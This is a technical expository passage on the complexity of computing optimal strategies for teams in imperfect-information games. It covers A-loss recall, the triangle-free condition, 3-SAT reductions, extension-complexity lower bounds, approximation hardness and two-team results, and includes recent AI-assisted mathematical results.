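| Matching bits | N | (M, pick 0) and (M, pick 1) | same set, different actions | pass |
| Bit-signalling | B0 | (A0, announce 0) and (A1, announce 0) | different sets | fail |
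| Four-clause | X | (clause (x or y), name x) and (clause (x or not y), name x) | different sets | fail |

In the bit-signalling game, chance determines whether play goes through A0 or A1. Teammate 2 knows from the joint plan what teammate 1 will announce at each set, but not which set teammate 1 has reached. If the plan is "always announce 0", both nodes in B0 remain possible. In the four-clause game, teammate 1 sees a clause drawn by chance that teammate 2 never sees. If the plan is always to name x, four nodes remain possible at X.

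Zhang and Sandholm also call A-loss recall "common external information", which suggests a quick test to run before comparing sequences. A team passes if each move by chance or an opponent is either unknown to every member or common knowledge among them. A game in which partners receive separate private hands, such as bridge or poker with colluding players, will usually fail.

### Changing the order of the moves

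Some games fail the second check only because of the order in which the tree lists the moves. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) illustrates this with a game for two teammates, Alice and Bob. Chance rolls a die numbered from 0. Alice learns only which pair the result is in (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), then chooses heads or tails. Bob also chooses heads or tails, but sees neither the die nor Alice's choice. They win if their choices match after an even roll or differ after an odd one.

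The game does not have A-loss recall in its original order, because the sequences leading to Bob's information set pass through different information sets of Alice's. But Bob sees nothing before moving, so the tree can put Bob's move first, as long as Alice does not see it. The sequence leading to Bob's set is then always empty, and the sequences leading to each of Alice's sets differ only in Bob's action, so the reordered game has A-loss recall.

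Reordering is harmless because a leaf weight is the probability that the plan contains certain actions, whatever order they come in. Gimbert and colleagues say that a game has "shuffled A-loss recall" if reordering the team's actions on the paths to the leaves can produce a game with A-loss recall. Their test works on the list of team actions leading to each leaf:

1. Divide the lists into groups so that no information set appears in more than one group, making the groups as small as possible.
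2. In each group, look for an information set that appears in every list, and put it first. If there is none, the game fails.
3. For each action at that set, take the lists that contain the action, delete it from them, and repeat the process on what remains.

If several information sets appear in every list, the algorithm can choose any of them, so it never has to backtrack. It runs in time proportional to the number of leaves and produces the reordered game if one exists.

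The bit-signalling game fails this test too. Each list contains one action from A0 or A1 and one from B0 or B1. All the lists belong to one group, but no set appears in all of them. In the four-clause game, each list contains one of four clause sets and either X or Y, so no set appears in every list.

### The triangle-free condition

Farina and Sandholm give a condition for two players with perfect recall under which the pair equations are exact. Two information sets of different players are connected if some path through the tree crosses both. The game is triangle-free if it is impossible to find

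- two different sets I₁ and I₂ of teammate 1, both preceded by the same sequence of teammate 1, and
- two different sets J₁ and J₂ of teammate 2, both preceded by the same sequence of teammate 2,

such that I₁ is connected to J₁, I₁ to J₂, and I₂ to J₂.

The three connections form a chain J₁ – I₁ – J₂ – I₂. If no such chain exists, then for any fixed pair of preceding sequences, the connected sets form separate stars. In each star, one central set is connected to any number of outer sets, which have no other connections.

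In a star, we can construct valid weights step by step. We first split the known weight among the actions at the central set. We then split each result among the actions at each outer set and add up the entries to get the total weight of each outer action. An outer set has only one neighbour, so each of its actions gets only one total. In a chain, I₁ and J₂ each have a second neighbour, so the totals for their actions can differ, as they did in the bit-signalling game.

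Farina and Sandholm prove that in a triangle-free game, every corner of the polytope defined by the pair equations has only 0s and 1s as coordinates, so the linear program over pairs is exact. Farina and colleagues apply this result to two teammates facing an opponent and obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a team correlated equilibrium.

A two-player game is always triangle-free if both players see every chance move. Some games with private chance moves are triangle-free too. In the Alice and Bob game, Bob has only one information set, so it is the centre of a star with Alice's sets around it. Zhang and Sandholm describe triangle-freeness as roughly meaning that the team's decisions can be reordered into a tree with A-loss recall.

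Farina and colleagues tested ten versions of four benchmark games, with each of the three players in turn as the opponent. Both versions of Goofspiel passed, whichever player was the opponent. The other eight versions, which were of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's dice, all failed. In those three games, each teammate holds a card or die that the other cannot see.

The four-clause game must also fail, because its pair program gives the value 1 instead of 3/4. A direct check confirms this. All the teammates' sets are preceded by empty sequences, and each clause set is connected to both X and Y, so one chain is

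X – (x or y) – Y – (x or not y).

The bit-signalling game contains the chain B0 – A0 – B1 – A1 and also fails the condition, yet its pair program returns the right value. Failing the condition removes the guarantee that the program is exact, but its answer may still be right.

### Games that fail every check

A game can fail all four checks and still be easy to solve, most simply because it is small. The bit-signalling game has only sixteen joint plans, so a program that lists them all is practical.

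Zhang and Sandholm describe a family of games that fail the triangle-free test but stay easy to solve as they grow. Chance gives teammate 1 a type, 0 or 1, and teammate 1 picks one of k actions. Chance then gives teammate 2 a type, 0 or 1, and teammate 2 picks one of two actions, knowing only their own type. Every information set of one teammate is connected to every information set of the other, so the game is not triangle-free. No information set appears in every list of team actions.

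But teammate 2 has only four plans, since each plan picks one of two actions for each of two types. The team can choose one of these plans first and then choose an action for each of teammate 1's types. This takes one weight for each plan and one for each combination of a plan with a type and action of teammate 1, or 4 + 8k in total. Each leaf weight is the sum of the two combination weights that match the leaf. Their plans differ only in the action for the type teammate 2 doesn't have at that leaf. The tree has 8k leaves, so the program is about as large as the tree.

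The same construction gives 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 weights for the bit-signalling game and 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 for the four-clause game. Those 36 weights are the extra unknowns that removed the contradiction from the pair program.

Gimbert and colleagues generalise this idea with shuffle depth, which is roughly the number of information sets the team must decide in advance before the rest of the game passes the reordering test. For a game of depth k, their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of leaves raised to the power k + 1, so it solves any family of games with bounded depth in polynomial time. A version of the Alice and Bob game where Bob sees Alice's choice but not the die has an information structure like that of the bit-signalling game. Its depth is 2 however many faces the die has, and the equivalent game with A-loss recall is only quadratically larger. Other programs also stay small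 when teammates have little information they do not share.

Gimbert and colleagues also prove that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent game with A-loss recall, but the equivalent game can be much larger. They construct trees with on the order of n² leaves for which the smallest such equivalent has at least on the order of 2ⁿ leaves.

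## Proving that the problem is intractable

A game can fail every check in the previous section and still have an undiscovered fast solution method. To rule this out in general, a proof has to cover all methods at once. The standard proof shows that a fast algorithm for team games would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

### The theorem

The decision version of the problem is to determine whether the team can guarantee an expected payoff of at least a given number v in a given team game, written as a tree with rational payoffs and chance probabilities. This is NP-hard even when the team has only two members, each with perfect recall, and faces no opponent.

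In *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs*, Chu and Halpern (2001) proved that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP, for a very simple class of games. In these games, chance moves once, each player then moves once, and all players receive the same payoff.

Showing that the problem is in NP is the easy half of the proof. Without an opponent, the team has an optimal pure plan, and a verifier can compute that plan's expected payoff in one pass through the tree. The plan is therefore a short, checkable proof of a "yes" answer, as NP requires.

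### Turning a formula into a game

The hardness part of the proof starts from 3-SAT. The input is a formula with m clauses, such as (x or not y or z), each containing three different variables with or without "not". The task is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP.

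Zhang and Sandholm turn any such formula into a larger version of the four-clause game. Chance picks one of the formula's m clauses, each with probability 1/m, and teammate 1 names one of that clause's three variables. The other rules stay the same.

The tree has one root, m nodes where teammate 1 moves, 3m nodes where teammate 2 moves and 6m leaves, for a total of 10m + 1 nodes. A computer can build the tree in time roughly proportional to the length of the formula.

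Teammate 1 has m information sets with one node each. Teammate 2 has one information set per variable, with a node for every clause that contains the variable. Each teammate moves only once in any play, so both have perfect recall. The coordinator does not have perfect recall if a variable occurs in two clauses.

### The value of the game

A pure plan for teammate 2 is a setting of all the variables. If this setting makes a clause true, at least one variable in the clause has the right truth value, and the team wins if teammate 1 names it. If the setting makes the clause false, all three variables have the wrong truth value, and the team loses whichever one teammate 1 names. When teammate 1 replies as well as possible, the team therefore wins on exactly the clauses that the setting makes true, so

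value of the game = (largest number of clauses that a single setting makes true) / m.

The value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable. If not, every setting leaves at least one clause false, so the value is at most 1 − 1/m. Zhang and Sandholm place the threshold v halfway between the two, at 1 − 1/(2m). The team can reach v if and only if the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time algorithm for team games would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which proves the theorem.

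The gap of 1/m can't be any wider in general. Three variables x, y and z allow eight different clauses, and every setting makes exactly one of them false. The game built from all eight clauses has 81 nodes and a value of 7/8. Removing the clause (x or y or z) raises the value to 1, because the other seven are all true when x, y and z are false.

The reduction needs clauses with three variables because a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a formula with two variables per clause is satisfiable. It is therefore easy to decide whether the value is exactly 1 in larger versions of the original four-clause game. But finding the largest number of clauses that can be true at once is NP-hard even with two variables per clause, so deciding whether the value of those games reaches other thresholds is hard.

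### Divided information, not randomisation

In these games the team has an optimal pure plan, so correlated and independent play have the same value. The theorem therefore applies to both, and the difficulty does not come from finding the right probabilities.

Choosing the two teammates' plans together is hard, but choosing either plan is easy when the other is known. Teammate 1 can name, for each clause separately, a variable that makes it true. Teammate 2 can choose, for each variable separately, the setting that wins on more of the clauses for which teammate 1 names that variable.

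Letting the teammates take turns improving their plans doesn't solve this. Suppose the formula has only two clauses, (x or y) and (x or not y). Setting x to true makes both clauses true, so the value is 1. But suppose teammate 1 always names y, and teammate 2 sets x to false and y to true. The team then wins on the first clause and loses on the second. Teammate 1 gains nothing by naming x for the second clause, because x is false. Teammate 2 gains nothing by changing y, because that would only swap which clause the team wins, and changing x has no effect, because teammate 1 never names it. Neither teammate can improve the result alone, so the team stays at 1/2.

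The game is hard because teammate 2 must give a variable the same setting in every clause that contains it, while only teammate 1 knows which clause is in play.

### Who proved which result

Koller and Megiddo's 1992 hardness result concerned a single player with imperfect recall facing an opponent. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, describe it as a result about behavioural strategies, which correspond to independent play in a team. The result holds even without chance moves. Chu and Halpern gave the theorem its present form by removing the opponent and dividing the decisions among several players.

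In 2008, von Stengel and Forges published a related result for two-player games with a mediator, the setting in which they introduced the pair equations. The equations are exact when there are no chance moves, and finding a best equilibrium then takes polynomial time, but the problem is NP-hard when chance moves are allowed. When both players have the same payoffs, the best equilibrium is the best joint plan, so the two hardness results are closely connected.

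Zhang and Sandholm restated the theorem for team correlated equilibrium, crediting it to Chu and Halpern, and gave the 3-SAT proof above. A game with an opponent is at least as hard, because a game without one is the special case in which the opponent never moves. Carminati and colleagues prove that the problem belongs to a higher complexity class when both sides are teams.

### Games without chance moves

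In the 3-SAT game, chance picks a clause that only teammate 1 sees. Suppose an opponent picks it instead. If the formula is satisfiable, the team still always wins. If it isn't, the team wins with probability at most 1 − 1/m against an opponent who picks each of the m clauses with equal probability, even if the teammates randomize together using a shared coin. The same threshold separates the two cases, so removing chance doesn't make optimal correlated play against an opponent any easier to compute.

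If there are no chance moves and no opponent, the team's problem is trivial. Each pure plan leads to a single leaf, and the team can reach any leaf with some plan, so it can pick the leaf with the highest payoff. Hansen and colleagues point out that finding an optimal pure strategy takes linear time even for an absentminded player. The algorithm only has to skip leaves whose paths take different actions at the same information set.

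They also prove that finding an optimal behavioural strategy for such a player is NP-hard, with no opponent and no chance moves. Their proof uses the player's own forgetfulness to generate random numbers. Suppose a 3-SAT formula has m = 2^k clauses. The game begins with 2k choices between left and right, all in the same information set, so the player goes left with the same probability p each time. The choices come in pairs:

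- Left then right stands for the bit 0, and right then left for the bit 1.
- Two identical choices in a pair end the game with payoff 0.
- If all k pairs produce a bit, the k bits select a clause.

The player, who does not remember the clause, then sets its three variables and gets a payoff of 1 if the clause is true. Each clause comes up with probability (p(1 − p))^k, which is at most 1/4^k = 1/m². With m clauses, the expected payoff is at most 1/m. The player can reach this bound only with p = ½ and a setting of the variables that makes every clause true.

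This version depends entirely on independent randomisation, because a pure strategy always goes the same way and gets 0, as does any mixture of pure strategies. It also requires absentmindedness, which a team of players with perfect recall never has, so it doesn't contradict the linear-time method for teams.

Hansen and colleagues found a similar boundary for two individual players with perfect recall. Without chance moves, the pure strategy with the best guarantee can be found in linear time. Blair, Mutchler and van Lent had shown that the same task is NP-hard with chance moves. The sequence form avoids this difficulty by allowing randomised strategies, but the 3-SAT game is hard whether or not the team randomises.

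### What NP-hardness implies for linear programs

Suppose an algorithm could convert any team game, in polynomial time, into a linear program whose optimum is the team's value. Since linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, 3-SAT could then be solved in polynomial time too, and P would equal NP. This argument holds whatever unknowns and constraints the program uses, so it covers untried repairs as well as the failed ones described earlier.

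The proof of intractability assumes that someone can construct the linear program quickly. A short program might exist for every game but be extremely hard to find. Ruling out short programs altogether takes a slightly different argument, because a program for one particular game can be trivially short. If the game's value is 7/8, the program "maximise q subject to q ≤ 7/8" has the right optimum, but writing it requires already knowing the value. The useful question is whether the strategy polytope has a short description that works for all payoffs.

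We can build a single game tree from all M = 8 × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible clauses on n variables. For n = 10, this gives 960 clauses and 5,760 leaves. To represent any formula on these variables, we keep the payoffs at the leaves under its clauses and set all other payoffs to 0. A formula with m clauses is satisfiable if and only if the game's value is m/M. The formula affects only the payoffs, so all formulas on n variables share one strategy polytope.

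If this polytope had a short description for every n, we could store that description and use it to decide any formula on n variables by linear programming. Finding the description might take a very long time, but the same one would work for all formulas of that size. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve with short stored help that may depend on the length of the input, but not on the input itself. Short descriptions of all strategy polytopes would therefore put every problem in NP into P/poly.

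This is a weaker conclusion than P = NP, since the stored help might be impossible to compute quickly. Most complexity theorists still consider it very unlikely. Karp and Lipton proved that it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of complexity classes built on top of NP, to its second level.

The argument still has a gap, because the coefficients in a short description could be real numbers with infinitely many digits, which nobody can store. *Some 0/1 polytopes need exponential size extended formulations* (Rothvoß, 2011) closes this gap by rounding the coefficients. The method selects a subset of the description's equations so that every other equation is a linear combination of them with multipliers between −1 and 1. These multipliers can't magnify the rounding errors, so the rounded equations still distinguish permitted 0/1 points from forbidden ones.

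### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open at the beginning of December 2026, although AI had recently settled several related problems. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof by a human or a machine.

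Others expect a proof of P ≠ NP sooner. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) responded by raising a personal estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent. The next day, after another result, Aaronson wrote that a proof "is not far", as quoted in *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

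The estimate had earlier fallen from 97 to 95 per cent because of a result about 3-SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, implies that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some constant c greater than 1. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI announced a similar result at almost the same time.

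NP-hardness is therefore no longer evidence that the 3-SAT game requires time fully exponential in the number of variables, though it still rules out polynomial time if P ≠ NP. Lower bounds that rest on the refuted hypothesis, including one by Carminati and colleagues for games of imperfect recall, are no longer supported. However, the new algorithms make no practical difference to team games. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

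### A bound that needs no assumption

Another argument shows limits of linear programming without assuming P ≠ NP. It concerns extended formulations, which are exact linear descriptions of a polytope that may use any number of extra variables. For example, the sequence-pair program is an extended formulation of the strategy polytope in triangle-free games. The size of an extended formulation is its number of inequalities.

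Interest in lower bounds on the size of linear programs began with attempts in 1986 and 1987 to prove P = NP by writing a small linear program for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. Yannakakis showed that any such program that treats all cities symmetrically must be exponentially large. Fiorini, Massar and colleagues (2011), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization*, removed the symmetry condition and proved that no polynomial-size program describes the travelling salesman polytope exactly. Their proof starts with the correlation polytope, which also appears inside the strategy polytope of a simple team game.

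In this game, the team has two members and no opponent:

1. Chance draws two numbers i and j independently, each from 1 to n.
2. Teammate 1 sees only i and answers 0 or 1.
3. Teammate 2 sees only j and answers 0 or 1.

The tree has 4n² leaves, and their payoffs don't matter for the argument. Each teammate moves once, so both have perfect recall. A pure plan consists of bits a₁, …, aₙ for teammate 1 and b₁, …, bₙ for teammate 2. Let xᵢⱼ(s, t) be the weight of the leaf where chance draws i and j and the teammates answer s and t. Under a pure plan, this weight is 1 if aᵢ = s and bⱼ = t, and 0 otherwise.

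Now require the teammates to give the same answer whenever i = j. In terms of leaf weights, this means

Σ (xᵢᵢ(0, 1) + xᵢᵢ(1, 0)) = 0, with the sum running over i from 1 to n.

Leaf weights are never negative, so this sum is at least 0 everywhere in the strategy polytope. The points where it equals 0 form a face, a flat part of the polytope's boundary. The corners of this face are the 2ⁿ pure plans with aᵢ = bᵢ for every i, one for each list of n bits.

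For each such list, write down the n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is yᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. The correlation polytope COR(n) consists of all weighted averages of these 2ⁿ tables. On the face, xᵢⱼ(1, 1) is exactly yᵢⱼ, and the other weights follow from the table:

xᵢⱼ(1, 0) = yᵢᵢ − yᵢⱼ,
xᵢⱼ(0, 1) = yⱼⱼ − yᵢⱼ,
xᵢⱼ(0, 0) = 1 − yᵢᵢ − yⱼⱼ + yᵢⱼ.

These formulas are linear, so they hold for every weighted average of the corners as well as for the corners themselves. The face is therefore a copy of COR(n) in different coordinates.

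Adding the equation above to any exact description of the whole strategy polytope gives an exact description of the face. This adds no inequalities, so the strategy polytope needs at least as many inequalities as COR(n). Fiorini and colleagues proved that the number needed for COR(n) grows exponentially with n. Kaibel and Weltge (2013) improved the bound to 1.5ⁿ in *A Short Proof that the Extension Complexity of the Correlation Polytope Grows Exponentially*.

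For n = 100, the game has 40,000 leaves, but every exact linear description of its strategy polytope has more than 400 quadrillion inequalities. For L leaves, the lower bound is 1.5^(√L/2) inequalities, which grows faster than any polynomial in L.

### Why the correlation polytope needs so many inequalities

Let S be a set of indices, and let c be the number of indices in S whose bit is 1. The square (c − 1)² is never negative. Expanding it and replacing each product aᵢaⱼ by yᵢⱼ gives a linear inequality that holds throughout COR(n):

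Σ yᵢᵢ − 2 Σ yᵢⱼ ≤ 1,

where the first sum runs over i in S and the second over pairs i < j in S. A corner satisfies it with equality exactly when c = 1.

For n = 3 and S = {1, 2, 3}, this inequality excludes the table with ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. That table would require three bits that each equal 1 half the time and always differ from one another, which is impossible, but the pair equations from the second failed repair allow it. If the team wins by giving equal answers when i = j and different answers when i ≠ j, the program over pairs computes a value of 1, although the best real plan wins for only seven of the nine possible draws.

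There is one such inequality for each of the 2ⁿ sets S. A few inequalities with extra unknowns can sometimes replace a very long list, but Kaibel and Weltge show by a counting argument that this can't happen here.

We represent each corner of COR(n) by the set T of indices whose bit is 1. There are 3ⁿ pairs (S, T) of disjoint sets of indices, because each index can be in S, in T or in neither. We suppose that some extended formulation has r inequalities.

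1. Take any such pair (S, T). All corners that share exactly one index with S lie on the face where the inequality for S is an equality. The corner T shares no index with S, so it lies off that face. The extended formulation must therefore contain an inequality that is always an equality on the face, whatever the extra unknowns are, but not always at T. Assign the pair (S, T) to that inequality.
2. Suppose (S, T) and (S′, T′) belong to the same inequality. Then S and T′ can't share exactly one index. If they did, T′ would lie on the face for S, and the inequality would always be an equality there. But the pair (S′, T′) belongs to the inequality precisely because it is not always an equality at T′.
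3. A collection of pairs that obeys this rule has at most 2ⁿ members. To prove this by induction, let S and T be disjoint sets that don't contain the index n. The collection can't include both (S ∪ {n}, T) and (S, T ∪ {n}), because S ∪ {n} and T ∪ {n} share exactly one index. Put pairs with n in the first set into one group and pairs with n in the second set into another. A pair with n in neither set can go into a group that doesn't contain its counterpart with n added. Deleting n then never makes two pairs in the same group identical, and each group still obeys the rule. By induction, each has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ members.
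4. Each of the r inequalities therefore accounts for at most 2ⁿ of the 3ⁿ pairs, so r is at least 3ⁿ/2ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ.

The size of the description depends on how chance links the teammates' information sets. These links form a graph with one vertex for each information set and an edge for each pair (i, j) that chance can draw. The strategy polytope is a copy of this graph's correlation polytope, whose points have entries only for the graph's vertices and edges. *Extension Complexity of the Correlation Polytope* (2018) proves that the smallest exact description has size 2^Θ(t + log k), where k is the number of vertices and t is the treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. The Θ means that the exponent is correct up to a constant factor. If the graph is a tree, t is 1 and the description is short. If chance can draw every pair, t is n and the size is exponential in n.

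### Exact descriptions and other algorithms

The exponential bound would hold even if P equalled NP. It applies to exact descriptions of the strategy polytope and doesn't show that finding the team's best plan takes exponential time.

An algorithm can exploit the structure of a problem without describing all its solutions in one small linear program. Perfect matchings are an example. A perfect matching divides the vertices of a graph into pairs joined by edges, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best one. Yet Rothvoß proved that any exact linear description of the perfect matching polytope has at least exponential size.

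Linear programming can also solve a problem without describing its polytope exactly. *Polynomial size linear programs for problems in P* (2014) proves that every yes-or-no problem in P/poly has a "weak" extended formulation of polynomial size. The construction starts from a circuit that decides the problem and replaces each logic gate with four linear inequalities. When the input bits are all 0 or 1, these inequalities force the output to be correct. The polytope may contain fractional points that an exact description would exclude, but a suitable objective function still gives the right answer. If P equalled NP, polynomial-size programs of this kind would therefore exist for the yes-or-no question about team games.

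## Placing the problem exactly: approximation, two teams and parameters

Because the problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact value of every team game unless P = NP. Accepting a nearly optimal strategy does not make the problem easy in general, and neither does accepting an algorithm that is fast only when teammates have almost the same information. Replacing the single opponent with a second team makes the problem harder still.

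### Accepting a small error

For a formula with m clauses, the value of the 3-SAT game is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and can be as high as 1 − 1/m if it isn't. With a thousand clauses, an algorithm accurate to within one per cent can't tell these cases apart. The reduction therefore leaves open whether good approximations are easy to find.

Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas with three variables per clause from formulas in which no setting makes more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses true. The value of the 3-SAT game is the largest fraction of clauses that any setting makes true, so it is also NP-hard to distinguish team games with value 1 from team games with value at most 7/8 + ε. An algorithm that always found a plan within 0.12 of the optimum would make this distinction, so no such algorithm runs in polynomial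 time unless P = NP.

In these games, the team can always secure 7/8 in polynomial time, but guaranteeing any fixed improvement is NP-hard. A clause is false for only one of the eight settings of its variables, so a random setting makes it true with probability 7/8. An algorithm can fix the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of true clauses. The final setting makes at least 7/8 of the clauses true, and teammate 1 can then name a true variable in each of them.

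### Two provers, one round

The problem remains hard even when the allowed error is much larger than 1/8. The proof uses a variant of the 3-SAT game in which neither teammate's move affects what the other sees.

1. Chance picks a clause and one of its three variables.
2. Teammate 1 sees only the clause and gives values to all three variables that make it true.
3. Teammate 2 sees only the variable and gives it a value.
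4. The team wins if the two values for that variable agree.

Complexity theorists call this a two-prover one-round game. A verifier draws a pair of questions, sends one to each of two provers who can't communicate, and accepts or rejects their pair of answers. Both provers want the verifier to accept, so they are a team of two with no opponent, and each sees only its own question. Li and colleagues point out that such teammates must stick to one consistent set of answers, and that complexity theorists use this to show that several provers are more powerful than one.

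Suppose the best setting makes a fraction s of the clauses true. If teammate 2 uses this setting, teammate 1 can copy it on every true clause and always agree. On a false clause, teammate 1 must change at least one of the three values, so the team loses with probability at least 1/3. The value is therefore 1 − (1 − s)/3. For the formula made of all eight clauses on three variables, s is 7/8 and the value is 23/24.

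This gap is smaller than Håstad's, but repetition can widen it. Chance draws r independent pairs of questions, each teammate answers all r of their questions at once, and the team has to win every round. Ran Raz's parallel repetition theorem shows that if the original game's value is below 1, the repeated game's value falls exponentially as r grows. For any fixed r, the size of the tree remains polynomial. So for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish a team that can always win from one that can win with probability at most ε.

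### When each answer leaves one winning reply

Li and colleagues describe another game of this type, based on graph colouring. Each teammate sees one vertex and picks one of three colours. The team wins if teammates who see the same vertex pick the same colour and teammates who see neighbouring vertices pick different colours. A colour at one vertex leaves two winning colours at its neighbour. Deciding whether the team can always win is NP-hard.

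If every answer leaves the teammate exactly one winning answer, the game is a unique game, and it is easy to decide whether the team can always win. One example is the game from the previous section in which teammates see numbers i and j from 1 to 3 and must give equal bits when i = j and different bits otherwise. Suppose teammate 1 answers 0 to question 1. Teammate 2 must then answer 0 to question 1 and 1 to questions 2 and 3. At question 2, teammate 1 must match teammate 2's answer to question 2 and differ from their answer to question 3, which is impossible because both are 1. Starting with 1 leads to the same contradiction, so the value is below 1. In general, we can decide whether the team can always win by trying each possible answer to one question in every connected part of the game and following the consequences.

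This method fails when the team can win almost always but not always, because following the consequences through even one unwinnable pair of questions can give wrong answers everywhere else. In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that no fast method would work. The Unique Games Conjecture states that for every ε > 0 there is a number of possible answers for which it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games with value at least 1 − ε from unique games with value at most ε. The number of answers must grow as ε shrinks, since teammates who pick from q answers at random win with probability 1/q.

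OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming. A semidefinite program is a linear program with the extra condition that its unknowns, arranged in a table, must be the pairwise inner products of some set of vectors.

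One such problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. This means maximising a linear function over the correlation polytope, which appeared inside a team's strategy polytope in the previous section. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm, which uses a semidefinite program, always finds a division with at least 87.8 per cent of the largest possible number of edges between the groups. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher constant percentage is NP-hard.

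Two related results concern games in which the team can always win. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof for 2-to-1 games, in which each answer by one teammate leaves one winning reply and each answer by the other leaves two. This small freedom makes it NP-hard to distinguish a value of exactly 1 from a value near 0. Three weeks earlier, Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at MIT had published a proof for 4-to-1 games, according to the Chinese news article *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (虎嗅网, 2026). Their result implies that finding a valid colouring with any fixed number of colours greater than three is NP-hard, even for graphs that can be coloured with three.

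### The exact problem against one opponent

Against a single opponent with perfect recall, the team's problem is NP-complete, so it is no harder than 3-SAT. A pure plan served as the short proof that NP requires when there was no opponent, but against an opponent the team may need to randomize over plans. A probability distribution over exponentially many plans would be too long to serve as that proof.

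As Carathéodory's theorem showed earlier, some optimal lottery uses few plans. The program that lists every joint plan gives a limit on how many are needed, which depends on the number of the opponent's sequences instead of the number of leaves. Apart from the condition that no probability is negative, this program has one inequality for each of the opponent's sequences and one equation that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It has an optimal corner with no more nonzero unknowns than these constraints, however many plans it lists. The team therefore needs at most one more plan than the opponent has sequences. In the bit-signalling game, this limit is six of the sixteen plans, and the joint coin uses only two.

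The plan probabilities at such a corner solve a small system of linear equations, so they are fractions of manageable length. A verifier computes the leaf weights from the listed plans, then finds the opponent's best reply in linear time by working backwards through the tree. If the team gets at least v against that reply, the answer is "yes".

Independent play needs a different argument, because its best probabilities may be irrational. Carminati and colleagues round each action probability to a nearby fraction. If payoffs are bounded, the tree has N nodes, and no probability changes by more than δ, then the payoff changes by at most a constant times N²δ. A polynomial number of digits can make this error exponentially small, so the problem is NP-complete if such an error is acceptable.

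Without rounding, the problem is in ∃ℝ, the class of problems of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The variables in this case are the team's action probabilities and the opponent's dual unknowns q. ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that the exact problem is ∃ℝ-complete for a single player who may be absentminded, even without an opponent.

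### Two teams with shared randomness

If the opponent is also a team, the verifier can no longer check a lottery quickly, because finding the other side's best reply is NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues show that the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete if teammates can share randomness to correlate their play, and Σ₂ᴾ-complete if they must play independently.

The definitions of Δ₂ᴾ and Σ₂ᴾ both use an NP oracle, an imagined subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step. Δ₂ᴾ contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm with this oracle can answer in polynomial time. Σ₂ᴾ contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm with this oracle can check in polynomial time. These classes satisfy P ⊆ NP ⊆ Δ₂ᴾ ⊆ Σ₂ᴾ, and complexity theorists conjecture that no two of them are equal.

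Carminati and colleagues prove the upper bound for correlated play with the ellipsoid method. The method searches the team's strategy polytope X for a point x that guarantees at least v against every y in the other team's polytope Y. When a candidate x is wrong, the method needs a way to find a constraint that x violates.

- To check the guarantee, the algorithm looks for the other team's most harmful pure plan. This is an integer program, meaning a linear program whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and the oracle can solve it. If the plan holds the team below v, it gives a violated constraint.
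- To check that x lies in X, the algorithm uses a theorem by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver. If we can maximise any linear function over a polytope, we can also find a constraint that separates it from a point outside. Maximising over X means finding the team's best pure plan for given payoffs, which is again an integer program.

The whole search finds the exact answer in polynomial time with polynomially many oracle queries, even though neither polytope has a known short description.

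The matching lower bound uses a problem called Last-SAT. With a formula's variables in a fixed order, each satisfying setting can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, and the problem is to decide whether the last of these strings in dictionary order ends in 1. The answer is "yes" for (x or y), whose last string is 11, and "no" for (not x or not y), whose last string is 10. An algorithm with an NP oracle can find the last string one digit at a time, and Krentel proved that the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete.

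Carminati and colleagues turn a formula with n variables into a game between two teams of three:

1. Chance draws three variables independently. On each team, the first member sees the first variable, the second member the second, and the third member the third.
2. Each member sets their variable to true or false without seeing any other answer.
3. A team pays a large fine if two members set the same variable differently, or if its answers make a clause false.
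4. When a team's first member sets a variable to true, the team gets a bonus from the other side. The bonus is 2ⁿ for the first variable in the order and halves with each later one, so an earlier variable outweighs all later ones together.
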